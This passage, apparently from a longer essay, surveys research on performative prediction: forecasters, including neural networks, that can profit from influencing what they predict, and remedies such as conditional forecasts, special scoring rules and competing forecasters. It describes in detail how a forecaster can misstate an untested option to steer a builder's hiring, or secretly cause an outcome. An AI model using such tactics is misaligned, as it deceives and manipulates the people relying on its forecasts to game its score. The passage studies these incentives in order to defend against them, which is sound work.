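Several proposals try to keep the forecasts while removing the reward for influencing events. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* considers a forecaster that improves its forecast but treats the forecast's effect on the world as given. If the bridge website is about to publish 75%, such a program calculates that publishing this would make the chance 90%, changes the forecast to 90%, and stops. If it starts at 60%, it ends at 50%. The program represents its effect on readers and ends with an honest forecast, but it doesn't select the forecast that makes Friday more predictable. The starting forecast still determines whether the chance ends up at 90% or 50%.

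Other proposals change the score. For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show how to design scores whose best forecasts are as close to honest as anyone likes, provided there is a limit on how much the forecast influences the event. They prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. An honest forecaster could also still choose between 50% and 90%, and Oesterheld and colleagues consider it undesirable for a forecaster to have an incentive to make the more predictable of two honest forecasts come true. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, lets the user audit whether the forecaster misreported, and describes a simple class of scores that then removes the incentive to manipulate.

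A forecaster can also publish a separate forecast for each way people might respond. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid pandemic. A forecast of many infections leads the government to impose social distancing, so there are few infections, while a forecast of few leads it to do nothing, so there are many. Neither forecast comes true, but "many without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the government does. The bridge website could likewise publish a forecast of 90% if its readers buy and 50% if they don't.

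However, this gives the forecaster a new way to influence people. Suppose the builder asks for the chance of opening on time with each of two contractors, and will hire the one with the higher forecast. The true chances are 50% and 25%. If the forecaster is honest, the builder hires the first contractor and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25. If she says 20% for the first contractor and honestly says 25% for the second, the builder hires the second and her expected squared error falls to about 0.19. Her false forecast is never tested, because the first contractor isn't hired. Hudson recounts a proof by Othman and Sandholm that no score that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if there is one forecaster and the builder always takes the best-looking option.

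Hudson's own solution uses two forecasters and subtracts each one's score from the other's. Making the outcome more predictable helps both equally, so neither gains an advantage. For each contractor, the builder relies on whichever forecast is more favourable. If one forecaster falsely says 20% for the first contractor and the other honestly says 50%, the builder still hires the first. The liar's expected squared error is 0.34 and the honest forecaster's is 0.25, so the liar loses by 0.09. If both lie, either can gain 0.09 by telling the truth.

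Hudson tested the idea with small neural networks that forecast the results of eight possible actions. He deliberately trained them in a way that rewarded influencing which action a simulated decision-maker chose. With ordinary scoring, the networks became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about actions in general, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. When the networks competed, forecasts and results both kept improving. Competition also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned it.

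*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026, written with help from an AI model) also takes the choice away from the forecaster, by having it report a set of values instead of one. Readers who see a set that includes both 50% and 90% learn that they partly determine the outcome. But a proper score for such a forecast is hard to design, so an owner who wants to reward accuracy would need another way to measure it.

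Hudson's proofs assume that both forecasters know the true probabilities. If one of them could secretly delay the bridge after both had published, subtracting the scores would reward her for it, because she would have predicted the delay and her rival would not have. She would then be in the same position as the trader who buys an unlikely outcome for $0.02 and makes it happen.
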